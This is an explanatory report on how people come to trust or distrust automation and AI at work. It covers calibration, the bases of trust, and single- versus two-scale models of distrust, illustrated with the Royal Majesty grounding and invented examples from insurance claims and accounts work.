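# Trust and distrust in automation, and what they mean for adopting AI at work

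## What trust, distrust and reliance mean when the other party is a machine

Trust in automation is the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Automation here means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes both a ship's autopilot and an AI system that drafts contracts. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical equipment, have asked how this attitude forms and what people do because of it. Hardly anyone who works with a complex system understands it completely, so people decide partly by trust whether to use it and how closely to check it.

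### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), from which much of the later research takes its terms, opens with failures caused by relying on automation too much or too little. One was the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, steering by an autopilot that took the ship's position from GPS satellites. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the voyage. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna separated, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the change, according to a separate NTSB letter, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The displays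 still showed the ship on its planned track. At about 22:25 the next evening, it ran onto a shoal off Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. The fault had lasted some 33 hours, not the 24 that Lee and See give. The grounding injured none of the 1,509 people aboard and cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

The officers had plenty of chances to notice the error. A second receiver on the bridge, for the land-based radio system Loran-C, gave positions independently of the GPS. The navigator compared the two shortly before the cable failed and found them within about a mile of each other, but every position he plotted on the chart afterwards came from the GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared them twice on the second afternoon and again found a difference of about a mile, which is hard to reconcile with the ship being 17 miles off course a few hours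 later. Towards sunset he picked up a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not see it because of the glare, and he took it for the buoy partly because the GPS put the ship on its track, so the identification was not an independent check on the GPS.

The second officer, who relieved him at 20:00, did not routinely check the GPS against Loran-C. When lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights off the port side, he acknowledged the reports but took no action. Shortly before the grounding, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, the port lookout called out "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer acknowledged that too.

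Lee and See's opposite case comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the controllers' potential benefit. The psychologist Shoshana Zuboff described these operators in 1988.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two errors *misuse* and *disuse* in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, typically because a person has unknowingly broken an assumption the system depends on. Aboard the Royal Majesty, the assumption was that the receiver had a satellite signal. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. It rarely leads to an inquiry, because a system that is not in use does not itself cause an accident.

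Both words describe behaviour and leave the cause open. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB named the watch officers' overreliance on automated features, the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. Warier officers might have caught the fault, and so might an autopilot that could detect a lost signal. The words also imply that people either rely on automation or don't. Lee and See admit that this is a simplification, since automation can have many modes and people often rely on it by degrees.

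### How a word for people came to cover machines

Psychologists and organisational researchers had long studied trust between partners, between managers and employees, and between firms. According to Lee and See, Thomas Sheridan argued in 1975 that trust might play the same role between people and automation as it does between people. Bonnie Muir began studying the idea in the laboratory in the late 1980s, around the time Zuboff was reporting on trust among operators in real workplaces. John Lee and Neville Moray followed with experiments in the early 1990s and proposed that trust in automation rests on what a system does, how it works and why it exists. There was some reason to expect ideas about trust between people to apply to automation. People react socially to computers: software that says "You should definitely do this" tends to appeal to dominant users, and "Perhaps you should do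 this" to submissive ones. Trust also serves a similar purpose in both settings. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, expected trust to become more important as firms set up self-directed teams, because managers could no longer observe the work directly and would need a substitute for supervision. Operators are in a similar position when their equipment is too complex to understand fully.

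### Two definitions

Mayer and colleagues defined trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", where being vulnerable means having something to lose. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, and it holds whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict his reaction but don't trust him with bad news. People may also cooperate without trust because they have no alternative or because some outside control protects them.

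They also limited the definition to parties that the trusting person sees as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but, in their sense, does not trust the weather. The definition would seem to exclude a GPS receiver if read strictly. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions such as editing files, is harder to classify. Because the definition depends on what the trusting person perceives, an agent might meet the condition for some users but not others.

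Lee and See avoided the difficulty by defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An agent can be a person or a piece of automation, as long as it acts on the world on someone's behalf. The rest of this report uses "trust" in this sense. Both definitions involve exposure to loss, but they differ over what kind of mental state trust is, which affects how one measures it.

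### From belief to behaviour

To place the two, Lee and See used a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. For example, an accountant may have an AI system that reconciles ledgers. She believes that it found last month's errors and that a colleague thinks well of it. From these beliefs she forms an attitude, the overall judgement that the system will serve her well, and this is what Lee and See call trust. She then forms the intention to let it handle the quarterly accounts. If she goes on to do so, that behaviour is *reliance*. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which belongs at the stage of intention.

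Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argued in *Trust Us* that the definitions of trust as an attitude and as an intention fit together, because a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against perceived risk. In their example, a driver says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, then stays on her usual road.

This reconciliation slightly oversimplifies, because Mayer and colleagues place the comparison with risk one step later, between willingness and action. In their 1995 model, a person goes ahead if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. An experiment could in principle test this difference by raising the stakes of a task without changing the machine. Under the 1995 model, participants' willingness should stay the same and only their behaviour should change, whereas under the 2024 model their willingness should fall.

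Under either model, whether people use a system does not show whether they trust it. An operator may trust a system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An employee may use a tool she does not trust because her employer requires it, or because she has too much work to do by hand. According to Lee and See, researchers who define trust as behaviour would confuse it with other influences, including workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) and confidence in one's own skill. Wisniewski and colleagues consider use a reliable measure of trust only when an experiment controls for such outside factors.

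Researchers need to measure people's willingness to take a risk separately from their risk-taking. Mayer and colleagues recommended surveys for the first and observation of behavior for the second. They counted monitoring as the opposite of risk-taking, so usage logs alone can overstate how much people rely on AI. A programmer who calls on an AI agent forty times a day but reads every line it writes relies on it much less than the number of calls would lead a researcher to think.

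Two surveys that both report "trust scores" may have measured different things. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that the question "To what degree do you trust the AI?" captures the attitude, but many scales mix such questions with statements like "I understand what the algorithm should do". Understanding the algorithm may contribute to trust, but it is not the same as trusting it.

### Whether trust fits the system

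Whether high trust is good or bad depends on what the system can do. Lee and See call the match between trust and the system's capability *calibration*. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust and tends to lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it tends to lead to disuse.

Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of a system's capability. Organisational researchers use it for an active expectation that the other party will fail or do harm. A radiologist who thinks an excellent system is merely good distrusts it in Lee and See's sense, though she may be content to work with it. If she is certain that a bad system will fail, she distrusts it in the organisational sense but not in Lee and See's, because her attitude matches the system's capability. Wisniewski and colleagues use the word for the decision not to use a system. Below, *undertrust* means trust that falls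 short of capability, and *distrust* means only the active expectation of failure or harm. Researchers disagree over whether distrust in that sense is just very low trust or a separate attitude.

Calibration is one of several ways in which trust can match or fail to match a system's performance. An invented example shows how they differ. An AI system copies amounts from insurance claims into a database. It gets 95 of every 100 typed forms right and 55 of every 100 handwritten ones. Equal numbers of each arrive, so it gets 75 of every 100 forms right overall. Each clerk's trust is the number of forms in 100 that the clerk expects the system to get right.

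| Clerk | Typed forms (actual: 95) | Handwritten forms (actual: 55) | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75 | 75 | Right on average, wrong on both kinds |
| Ben | 78 | 72 | Sees a difference, but far too small a one |
| Chloe | 75 | 35 | Sees the full difference, but is 20 too low on each |
| Dev | 95 | 55 | Matches the system |

Ana's trust lacks *functional specificity* because it covers the system as a whole and does not distinguish its functions. She undertrusts the system by 20 points on typed forms and overtrusts it by 20 on handwritten ones. If she checks both piles equally, she will check the typed forms too much and the handwritten ones too little. A manager who compared her expectation with the overall success rate would not notice the problem.

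Ben does tell the functions apart, but his trust has poor *resolution*, which is how precisely differences in trust match differences in capability. The functions differ by 40 points in capability, but his trust in them differs by only 6. Chloe's resolution is perfect, since her trust differs by the full 40 points, but her calibration is poor.

Dev's trust seems well placed until the insurer introduces a new typed form and accuracy on typed claims drops to 70% for a month. If he still expects 95%, his trust lacks *temporal specificity*, meaning it does not follow changes in capability over time or between situations. The officers of the Royal Majesty had an extreme form of this problem. Their receiver suddenly lost its satellite fix, and they kept trusting it as much as before.

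Trust questionnaires usually ask for a rating, but there is no rule for which rating is right for a system that succeeds 75 times in 100. Researchers can therefore show more easily that trust rises and falls with a system's capability than that it is at the right level.

Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver whose outdated navigation system suggests a detour, when staying on the motorway would most likely get her to work slightly early. She may judge the system quite accurately and still take the detour because she underestimates her own ability to read the traffic. They would therefore judge appropriateness by whether she made the right choice about using the system in that situation. Lee and See's calibration compares a person's trust with the system's capability, so it does not capture her mistake, which is about her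 own ability.

Functional specificity has become pressing with AI agents, because one agent may do very different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes success rates for the coding agents its researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded without human intervention on an estimated 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a model learns), but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users. A researcher who expected the midpoint, 52%, for both would underestimate the agents by 27 points on monitoring and overestimate them by 27 on writing that code. Mayer and colleagues had made the same point about employees, arguing that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the addition "trust them to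 do what?"

The agents' record also improved quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finished 23% unaided in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If someone had decided in the spring how much to trust the agents, that judgment would seem badly out of date by the autumn.

OpenAI cautioned, however, that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to the agents, so the rise cannot be attributed to better capability alone. This makes trust harder to calibrate than in the insurance example, where the forms arrive whatever the clerks think of the system. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, presumably based partly on how much they trust the agents. If they learned to keep the hard serving code for themselves, the agents' overall success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.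 The higher rate would then be a poor reason to give the agents serving code, since it rose because researchers had stopped giving them that code.

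## What people base their trust on

A success rate, like those OpenAI published for its coding agents, is only one thing people can use to decide how far to trust a system. A programmer may also know something about how an agent works, or have an opinion about why the company wants people to use it. Organisational researchers categorised similar evidence about colleagues and bosses long before anyone needed to for AI, and most research on trust in machines still uses some version of their categories.

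### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Mayer and colleagues compared 23 earlier accounts of what leads one person to trust another, each of which named between one and ten qualities. Mayer and colleagues concluded that three qualities explain most of why a person is trusted. *Ability* is having the skills to get results in a particular field. *Integrity* means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. *Benevolence* means wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. They point out that Aristotle had a similar list. He thought listeners believe a speaker who they think has intelligence, character and goodwill.

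Trust in someone's ability depends on the task. Colleagues may trust an engineer to do a technical analysis but not to make the first call to an important customer. To see integrity in someone, people must accept the principles that person consistently follows. A manager may consistently pursue profit at any cost, but an employee who rejects that principle will not think he has integrity.

To show why all three qualities matter, Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee looking for a mentor. One candidate knows the profession and the company's politics, and everyone says he is honest. She might still not tell him about a serious mistake she had made, because he has no particular attachment to her and might use the information to benefit the company at her expense. Another candidate is fond of her but doesn't know who in the company should hear what, and could damage her career while trying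 to help. A lack of any one quality can therefore undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues leave open how severe the lack must be. If a manager treats other people badly but keeps doing favours for one employee, that employee may count on the favours or start to worry that she will be treated badly too.

Some field evidence supports the scheme. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees' trust in top management for 14 months. Over nine of those months they ran a quasi-experiment (a comparison without random assignment) and found that trust rose when the organisation introduced an appraisal system that employees considered more acceptable. Employees' perceptions of top management's ability, benevolence and integrity statistically accounted for the link between their view of the appraisal system and their trust.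 This fits the idea that employees treated a procedure as evidence about the people behind it.

### Performance, process and purpose

For machines, Lee and See replaced ability with *performance* (what the system does), integrity with *process* (how it works) and benevolence with *purpose* (why someone made it). They sorted the terms from 14 earlier accounts under these headings, but the fit is fairly loose. They count predictability as process in one account and as part of performance elsewhere, and five of the 14 accounts have nothing under process.

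Suppose a home insurer gives its claims handlers an AI system that reads each claim, drafts a decision to pay, pay in part or refuse, and explains why. Farah, a handler, approves or changes each draft and is accountable for the result.

Her evidence about performance is the drafts she has checked, and it probably makes the system look better than it is. She will hear about a wrongful refusal she missed only if the customer complains, and customers rarely complain about being paid too much. Her evidence also covers only past claims. She can learn little from two hundred good drafts on burst pipes about how the system will handle its first subsidence claim, just as the engineer's colleagues could learn little from her analyses about how she would handle a customer.

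Lee and See define process as how well the system's algorithms suit the situation and the operator's goals. It parallels integrity in that a machine may follow its rules without fail, but Farah still has to ask whether those rules are acceptable for this job. She can read the documentation, or resubmit a claim with a different postcode and see whether the decision changes. Operators of older equipment sometimes had better evidence. One whom Zuboff interviewed used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable away from them after computers came in. The system also generates the reasons in Farah's drafts, and these need not match whatever produced the decision, even though they may seem to show how the system works. Even a correct understanding can go out of date. If the insurer rewrites its flood policy and nobody updates the documents the system draws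 on, the drafts will consistently apply the old rules.

Farah learns about the system's purpose mostly second-hand, from the vendor's description, her manager's announcement and perhaps the targets introduced with the software. According to Lee and See, purpose often becomes a basis for trust only if someone has told the operator what the designers intended. This basis for trust fails when the insurer starts using the system for liability claims although the vendor built it for claims about damaged carpets, or when the announced reason for buying it was not the real one.

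Lee and See's account of purpose combines two ideas. The first is that people are using the system for what its designers intended, and the second, carried over from benevolence, is a positive orientation towards the person who trusts. A system can meet the first without the second, so its purpose supports a person's trust only if that person shares that purpose. If a vendor designs a system to cut payouts and an insurer uses it that way, the use fits the designers' intent, but a claims handler who wants to settle claims fairly still has no reason to trust it.

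People seem to distinguish the three bases to some extent. In a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, which Lee and See summarise, participants rated a simulated plant separately on each basis. Changes in how well the plant ran mainly affected the performance ratings, while a fault affected the process ratings most.

### Reasoning from one basis to another

Workers seldom have good evidence on all three bases, so they infer what they don't know. Farah notices that the system refuses a lot of claims above £10,000. She infers that it applies some kind of threshold, and from this that the insurer wants to limit large payouts. A colleague reasons in the opposite direction. He has heard that the vendor built the system to clear small claims quickly, so he expects it to use simple rules and therefore to produce poor drafts on complicated claims. Either of them could be wrong. For example,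 the system may refuse more large claims because they are more often missing documents.

Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences clash with what a person observes, or with each other. They cite Gabarro's 1978 finding that it is particularly damaging when a manager's actions contradict the intentions he has conveyed. Farah would face a similar clash if the insurer announced the system as a way to pay customers faster and it then drafted more refusals than her team used to issue, even if every refusal was correct under the policy.

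In experiments reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), operators ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. The operators were therefore presumably judging more than output, and took the sign as evidence about something else, such as the soundness of the equipment. A loss of trust in one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components, so the operators apparently reasoned about each component as a unit.

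Trust that rests on one basis is fragile because one piece of bad news can remove its only support. If Farah trusts the system just because its last 200 drafts were right, an absurd draft leaves her little reason to trust it. If she also knows how it reads documents, she may see that a blurred scan caused the mistake and keep trusting it with clean ones. Lee and See cite research on relationships between people, which found that trust with several bases was more stable than trust with one, and that trust based on understanding someone's motives was less fragile than trust based on reliable behaviour alone.

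If Farah inferred the system's process and purpose from its record, all three of her beliefs rest on the same evidence, and she may lose them all when the record turns bad. Stable trust is also not always desirable. The officers of the Royal Majesty had very stable trust in their GPS, even while it was giving the wrong position.

### Whether the bases come in a fixed order

The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna proposed in 1985 that trust between romantic partners develops in stages. At first it rests on *predictability*, when the partner behaves consistently enough to anticipate. Later it rests on *dependability*, a judgement about the partner's character rather than particular acts. Finally it rests on *faith*, the confidence that the partner will continue to care in circumstances where past behaviour is not enough to judge by. Bonnie Muir predicted in 1994 that trust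 in an unfamiliar machine would develop in the same order. Zuboff's operators had moved similarly from trial and error to an understanding of the technology and then to a leap of faith. Mayer and colleagues expected a different order for people at work. They thought integrity would matter most at the start, since people can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence would matter more later, as people dealt with each other directly.

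Muir tested her prediction in an experiment with Moray, which Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes and repeats. In the original, six male engineering students had to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. A pump sent raw milk to a heater. Milk that was too cool went round again, and milk that was too hot burned and went to waste. The students could run the pump by hand or leave it on automatic. In some sessions the pump did not deliver the flow they requested, and in some its display was wrong, either by a constant amount or at random.

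The operators repeatedly rated the pump by marking lines on a questionnaire. They rated its predictability (how far they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment), its dependability (how far they could count on it to do its job), and their faith in it (how well they thought it would cope with other states of the system in future). They also rated how much they trusted the pump overall. Muir and Moray then calculated which of the first three ratings best predicted overall trust at different points in the operators' experience.

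Faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, the reverse of the expected order. Lee and See offer a plausible explanation: the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it do anything. They conclude that the three bases of trust are not stages, and that people use whatever information they have. Even a label may be enough. In another study they cite, people thought a television set that showed only news had better content than one that showed all kinds of programmes. Workers, too, are often told what new software is for weeks before they have any record to judge it by.

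Jieun Lee's two replications, both with students in Japan, produced neither order.

| Experiment | Operators | Best predictor at start of training | At end of training | In the main experiment | Time on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1996 | 6 men, engineering | Faith | Dependability | Predictability | 12% |
| First replication | 12 men, mixed subjects | Dependability | Dependability | Dependability | 64% |
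| Second replication | 6 women and 6 men, engineering | Dependability | Faith | Dependability | 27% |

Jieun Lee suggests that people's initial trust in automation is different now because they have become so used to it since the 1980s. Students in the first replication used the automatic pump much more, which fits that explanation, but Lee also mentions cultural differences, and the students may have found manual control too hard.

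The samples are too small to settle much. In the first replication, three of the 12 students crashed the plant, which left nine for the analysis of the main experiment. The ratings were also correlated. After the first training session, dependability accounted for 92% of the variation in overall trust, predictability for 83% and faith for 69%, so dependability was only a somewhat better predictor than the others. Wording may explain part of dependability's lead, since counting on a pump to do its job is nearly the same as trusting it. The faith question is about how the pump will perform in future, which has little to do with anyone's motives, so the original result is weak evidence that trust began with purpose in Lee and See's sense. The experiments do show that it isn't safe to assume trust develops in a fixed sequence, in either direction.

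### The objection that machines have no goodwill

Some philosophers would say that these researchers were never studying trust. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone differs from merely counting on them, because trust depends on their goodwill. She tells the two apart by how people react when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular walks, might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he would not have betrayed them. A pump has no goodwill, so on this view an operator can count on it, but it is not the kind of thing anyone can trust.

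The objection applies most strongly to purpose. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, and that loyalty, benevolence and shared values are the most central elements of trust between people. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) make a similar concession about AI in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*. They write that ability translates reasonably well into functionality and reliability, but that benevolence and integrity are harder to apply to software that is not an agent.

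People may respond to machines in some of the ways they respond to each other. In *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), participants ran a simulated pasteurising plant and could hand over control of the pump. One group could hand it to an automatic controller, and the other to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust was related to handing over control in the same way in both groups, but less strongly with the supposed human. Trust also fell quickly in both groups when the controller's performance declined.

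One difference, according to Lee and See, was that participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand the pump to the supposed human, but no more or less likely to hand it to the automation. People care about a partner's opinion of them, and a pump controller doesn't have one. The results were also mixed in a 2002 brain-imaging study that Lee and See describe. When players cooperated repeatedly in a game, one brain region was active whether the partner was a person or a computer, and another was active only when the partner was a person.

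This evidence justifies using theories of trust between people to predict what operators will do. It doesn't rebut Baier's point about what trust presupposes, because treating a machine as if it could be kind, as people do when they plead with a car that won't start, doesn't show that it can be.

The other reply is to look for the goodwill in the people behind the machine. Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and the same goes for the employer who chooses and configures it. If Farah discovered that her insurer had set the system to refuse valid claims, she could reasonably feel betrayed by the insurer, but only disappointed by the software. This seems the better reply, because it keeps Baier's distinction and gives purpose something real to refer to. But developers train modern AI systems on data and do not specify each response, so a well-meaning vendor and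 employer can still deploy a system that treats some claimants unfairly. Their goodwill is evidence of what they intended, but Farah also needs evidence of how the system treats claimants.

The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means, since Lee and See's definition does not require the machine to have goodwill. Problems arise when a worker assumes a system has goodwill because it writes politely, which is more likely with a chatbot than with a pump.

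### Warmth and competence in generative AI

Researchers on AI often divide trust differently, into cognitive trust, which rests on judging evidence and performance, and affective, or emotional, trust, which rests on feelings such as closeness or being cared for. Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley used this division in their 2020 review, *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which covered some twenty years of experiments on robots, virtual assistants and AI embedded in other products. They found that cognitive trust depended on features such as reliability and transparency, while a humanlike appearance or manner mattered especially for emotional trust. They also warned that much of the evidence came from short experiments with small samples, which may be a poor guide to trust that develops over months at work.

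Nearly everyone who uses generative AI, which produces text, images or speech, converses with it. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what trust in these systems consists of. They collected 63 statements from existing questionnaires about machines and about people, and added nine from interviews and focus groups. They put these to 1,546 adults in China and the United States between November 2024 and April 2025. Then they used factor analysis, which groups statements people tend to answer alike, cut the list to 22 statements, and checked the grouping on a separate sample of 1,426. The result is the Human–AI Trust Scale, or HAITS.

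The statements fell into four groups. *Competence trust* includes "The AI is reliable". *Affective trust* includes "AI is my close friend". *Benevolence and integrity* includes the beliefs that the AI would keep a confidence and would not knowingly harm one's organisation. The fourth group, *perceived risk*, is the study's measure of distrust.

So trust based on warmth and trust based on competence were distinct, as Glikson and Woolley had found, but people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, with a correlation of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). When Sun and colleagues sorted the second sample into types, 54% of respondents scored high on all three kinds of trust and low on risk. Only 6% were "Rational Trusters", who rated the AI's competence highly but felt little attachment to it. How often people used generative AI and how important it was to them were both more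 closely related to affective trust than to competence trust. A single survey cannot show whether attachment leads to more use or results from it.

Integrity and benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues kept separate, merged into one factor. Sun and colleagues interpret it as institutional trust, the sense that using this kind of technology is normal and that it has adequate safeguards. The statements make that interpretation doubtful, because most come from research on friendship, and one is about whether the AI would think a person's worries were silly. Someone who agrees that a chatbot would keep a secret may be thinking of the provider's privacy policy or picturing a discreet friend. The score is the same either way, although only the privacy policy determines who can read the conversation.

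HAITS has no separate factor for process because none of its 22 statements covers how the AI works, and factor analysis can only group the questions that researchers include. The missing factor is therefore not evidence that users of generative AI don't care about process. The respondents were also members of online panels answering about AI in general, including its use for chatting and emotional support. A claims handler judging drafts at work may care less about whether the system feels like a friend and more about where it got the figure for the carpet.

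## Distrust as an attitude of its own

HAITS measures distrust as perceived risk and scores it separately from the three kinds of trust. This treats distrust as an attitude of its own, a view that organisational researchers have debated since the 1980s. If distrust is only the low end of trust, one score is enough, because whatever raises employees' trust in an AI system lowers their distrust by the same amount. If the two are separate, an employer may convince employees that the system works while they still expect it to harm them.

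### Three models

*Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017) describes three ways earlier research had modeled the relationship between trust and distrust. The simplest model puts them at opposite ends of one scale, so not trusting means distrusting. The psychologist Julian Rotter, who studied trust as a personality trait, took this view. So did Barber, whose 1983 definitions of trust and distrust differ only by the word "not". Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who had earlier defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, defended the single scale in 2007.

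Other researchers keep the single scale but add a neutral stretch in the middle. Zucker argued in 1986 that a broken expectation leaves people confused rather than distrustful. Ullmann-Margalit described a similar neutral state in 2004. People in the middle are unsure whether what they hear is true, so they neither accept it completely nor dismiss it. Some psychologists call this suspicion.

Sitkin and Roth (1993) and Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) used separate scales for trust and distrust, each running from low to high, so a person can be high on both or low on both.

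The models predict different outcomes when someone fixes a fault. Suppose the system that drafts decisions for Farah, the claims handler, keeps misreading scanned invoices and underpaying customers. She comes to expect underpayments, and then the vendor corrects the scanning.

| Model | Held by | Farah after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| One scale | Rotter; Barber; Schoorman, Mayer and Davis | Her trust rises, and her distrust falls by the same amount |
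| One scale with a neutral middle | Zucker; Ullmann-Margalit | She may stop expecting underpayments without yet counting on the system |
| Two scales | Sitkin and Roth; Lewicki, McAllister and Bies | She may count on it to read invoices and still expect it to underpay customers |

On the two-scale model, her distrust might survive because she thinks the insurer wants low payouts, and better scanning would not change that. Guo and colleagues warn managers that efforts to rebuild trust may not reduce distrust, and vice versa. Only studies of actual repair efforts can show how often this happens.

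### Unreliable work and clashing values

Sitkin and Roth argued that trust and distrust need separate scales because they have different causes. They linked trust to whether an employee does particular tasks reliably, and distrust to a general clash of values. People may stop relying on a colleague for deadlines after he misses one, but if he seems not to share the organisation's values, they start to doubt him in everything, presumably because they can't tell where the difference will show up next.

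The two problems also need different remedies. Sitkin and Roth thought that formal rules and contracts could restore confidence about a specific task, but worked poorly against a clash of values and could make it worse by increasing the distance between people. A contract that guarantees 99% accuracy on scanned invoices would address Farah's worry about scanning, but would not help if she thinks the insurer bought the system to underpay customers.

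Ordinary usage gives this some support. The political theorist Russell Hardin pointed out that we don't usually say we distrust a partner whose intentions we trust but whose competence we doubt. We say it when we think they are competent but doubt their intentions. However, Cho's 2006 study of consumers found something close to the opposite of Sitkin and Roth's pattern. Competence did more to prevent distrust than to build trust, while benevolence did the reverse.

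Online posts about AI do not fit Sitkin and Roth's account well either. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) used language models to label about 230,000 Reddit posts on generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. They found trust in 31% of posts and distrust in 26%. Of the posts with any distrust, about 88% involved unreliability and 66% incompetence, while only 16% involved malevolence, the belief that the AI means harm.

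This is weaker evidence against Sitkin and Roth than it seems, because the distrust label was broad. In one post that human annotators classed as distrust, a user asks why GPT-4 no longer follows simple instructions. Sitkin and Roth would call that a disappointed expectation about a task. The study therefore shows that people complain about AI mostly because it works badly, but it is weaker evidence about why they come to expect harm from it.

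### Setting dangers aside or guarding against them

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called trust and distrust functional equivalents because both make an uncertain situation manageable. Farah can't consider every way each draft might be wrong, so she needs to simplify. If she trusts the system, she ignores most of the bad possibilities and gets on with her work. If she distrusts it, she treats a bad outcome as likely and prepares for it.

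Distrust takes more effort than trust, however. McKnight and Chervany argued in 2001 that trust reduces complexity by itself, while distrust requires some further strategy. If Farah distrusts the drafts, she must also decide what to check and when to stop. Trust makes her more likely to miss a bad draft, and distrust makes her more likely to see a problem in a good one. Guo and colleagues suggest using these mistakes in experiments to tell the attitudes apart. If distrust is more than a lack of trust, people who merely lack trust should catch more bad drafts than people who trust, but raise fewer false alarms than people who distrust.

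It isn't clear which model Luhmann held. Guo and colleagues cite his remark that trust and distrust "can be increased side by side", which fits a model with separate scales for each. But *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) reports a classification by Basel and Brühl that places him with researchers who treat the two as mutually exclusive. The idea that trust and distrust are functional equivalents fits either model, since people can use two means to the same end together or choose between them.

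Lewicki, McAllister and Bies went furthest in treating trust and distrust as two separate scales. They defined distrust as confident negative expectations about another's conduct, and associated it with fear, scepticism and watchfulness. They associated trust with hope, faith and confidence. On this view, an employee may have no hopes for a new system and still not fear it. Trust and distrust can each be high or low, so they described four combinations. The invented examples below involve four people in an accounts department where an AI agent pays suppliers' invoices.

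| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | A clerk has seen months of correct payments. She lets the agent run and ignores an occasional odd entry. | A manager counts on the agent to pay correctly and on time, but expects a fraudster to fool it eventually. He lets it run, caps the amounts and phones any supplier whose bank details change. |
| **Low trust** | A new employee has never seen the agent work. He has no reason to count on it or to fear it. | A clerk saw the agent pay a forged invoice and expects it to happen again. She pays suppliers by hand where she can and checks every payment where she can't. |

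The new employee and the manager would probably both score near the middle of a single scale, although the new employee has no opinion and the manager has two strong ones. They also need different things from their employer. The new employee needs experience with the agent, and the manager needs the power to set the cap.

### Whether one scale is enough

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis replied that if trust and distrust are opposites, "there is little added value in treating them as separate constructs". This is partly an argument for simplicity, and it is persuasive because one scale can explain many cases that seem to mix trust and distrust. Guo and colleagues themselves list several. A company may trust a supplier's honesty but not its competence. Its accountants may trust the supplier while its sales team doesn't, or everyone may distrust the supplier at first and trust it later. One scale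 is enough for all of these cases if researchers specify who trusts whom, to do what, and when.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) apply the four combinations of high and low trust and distrust to chatbots. They consider high trust with high distrust the best combination. Their example, which is popular in research on AI, is a person who uses a chatbot to write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. But this person trusts the chatbot with one function and distrusts it with another, so the example also shows only functional specificity.

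The manager in the accounts department is a harder case, because he both trusts and distrusts the same agent doing the same job. A defender of the single scale could split the job into paying genuine invoices and spotting forged ones, and give him a different level of trust for each. Researchers can always split tasks further, but at some point it is simpler to add a second scale.

The more useful test is whether a distrust score predicts something that a trust score does not, such as how closely people check the automation. Few studies have shown this. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, point out that a study of online banking measured both attitudes but related them to the same causes and outcome, the intention to use the service. The study's researchers suggested monitoring as a better outcome for distrust.

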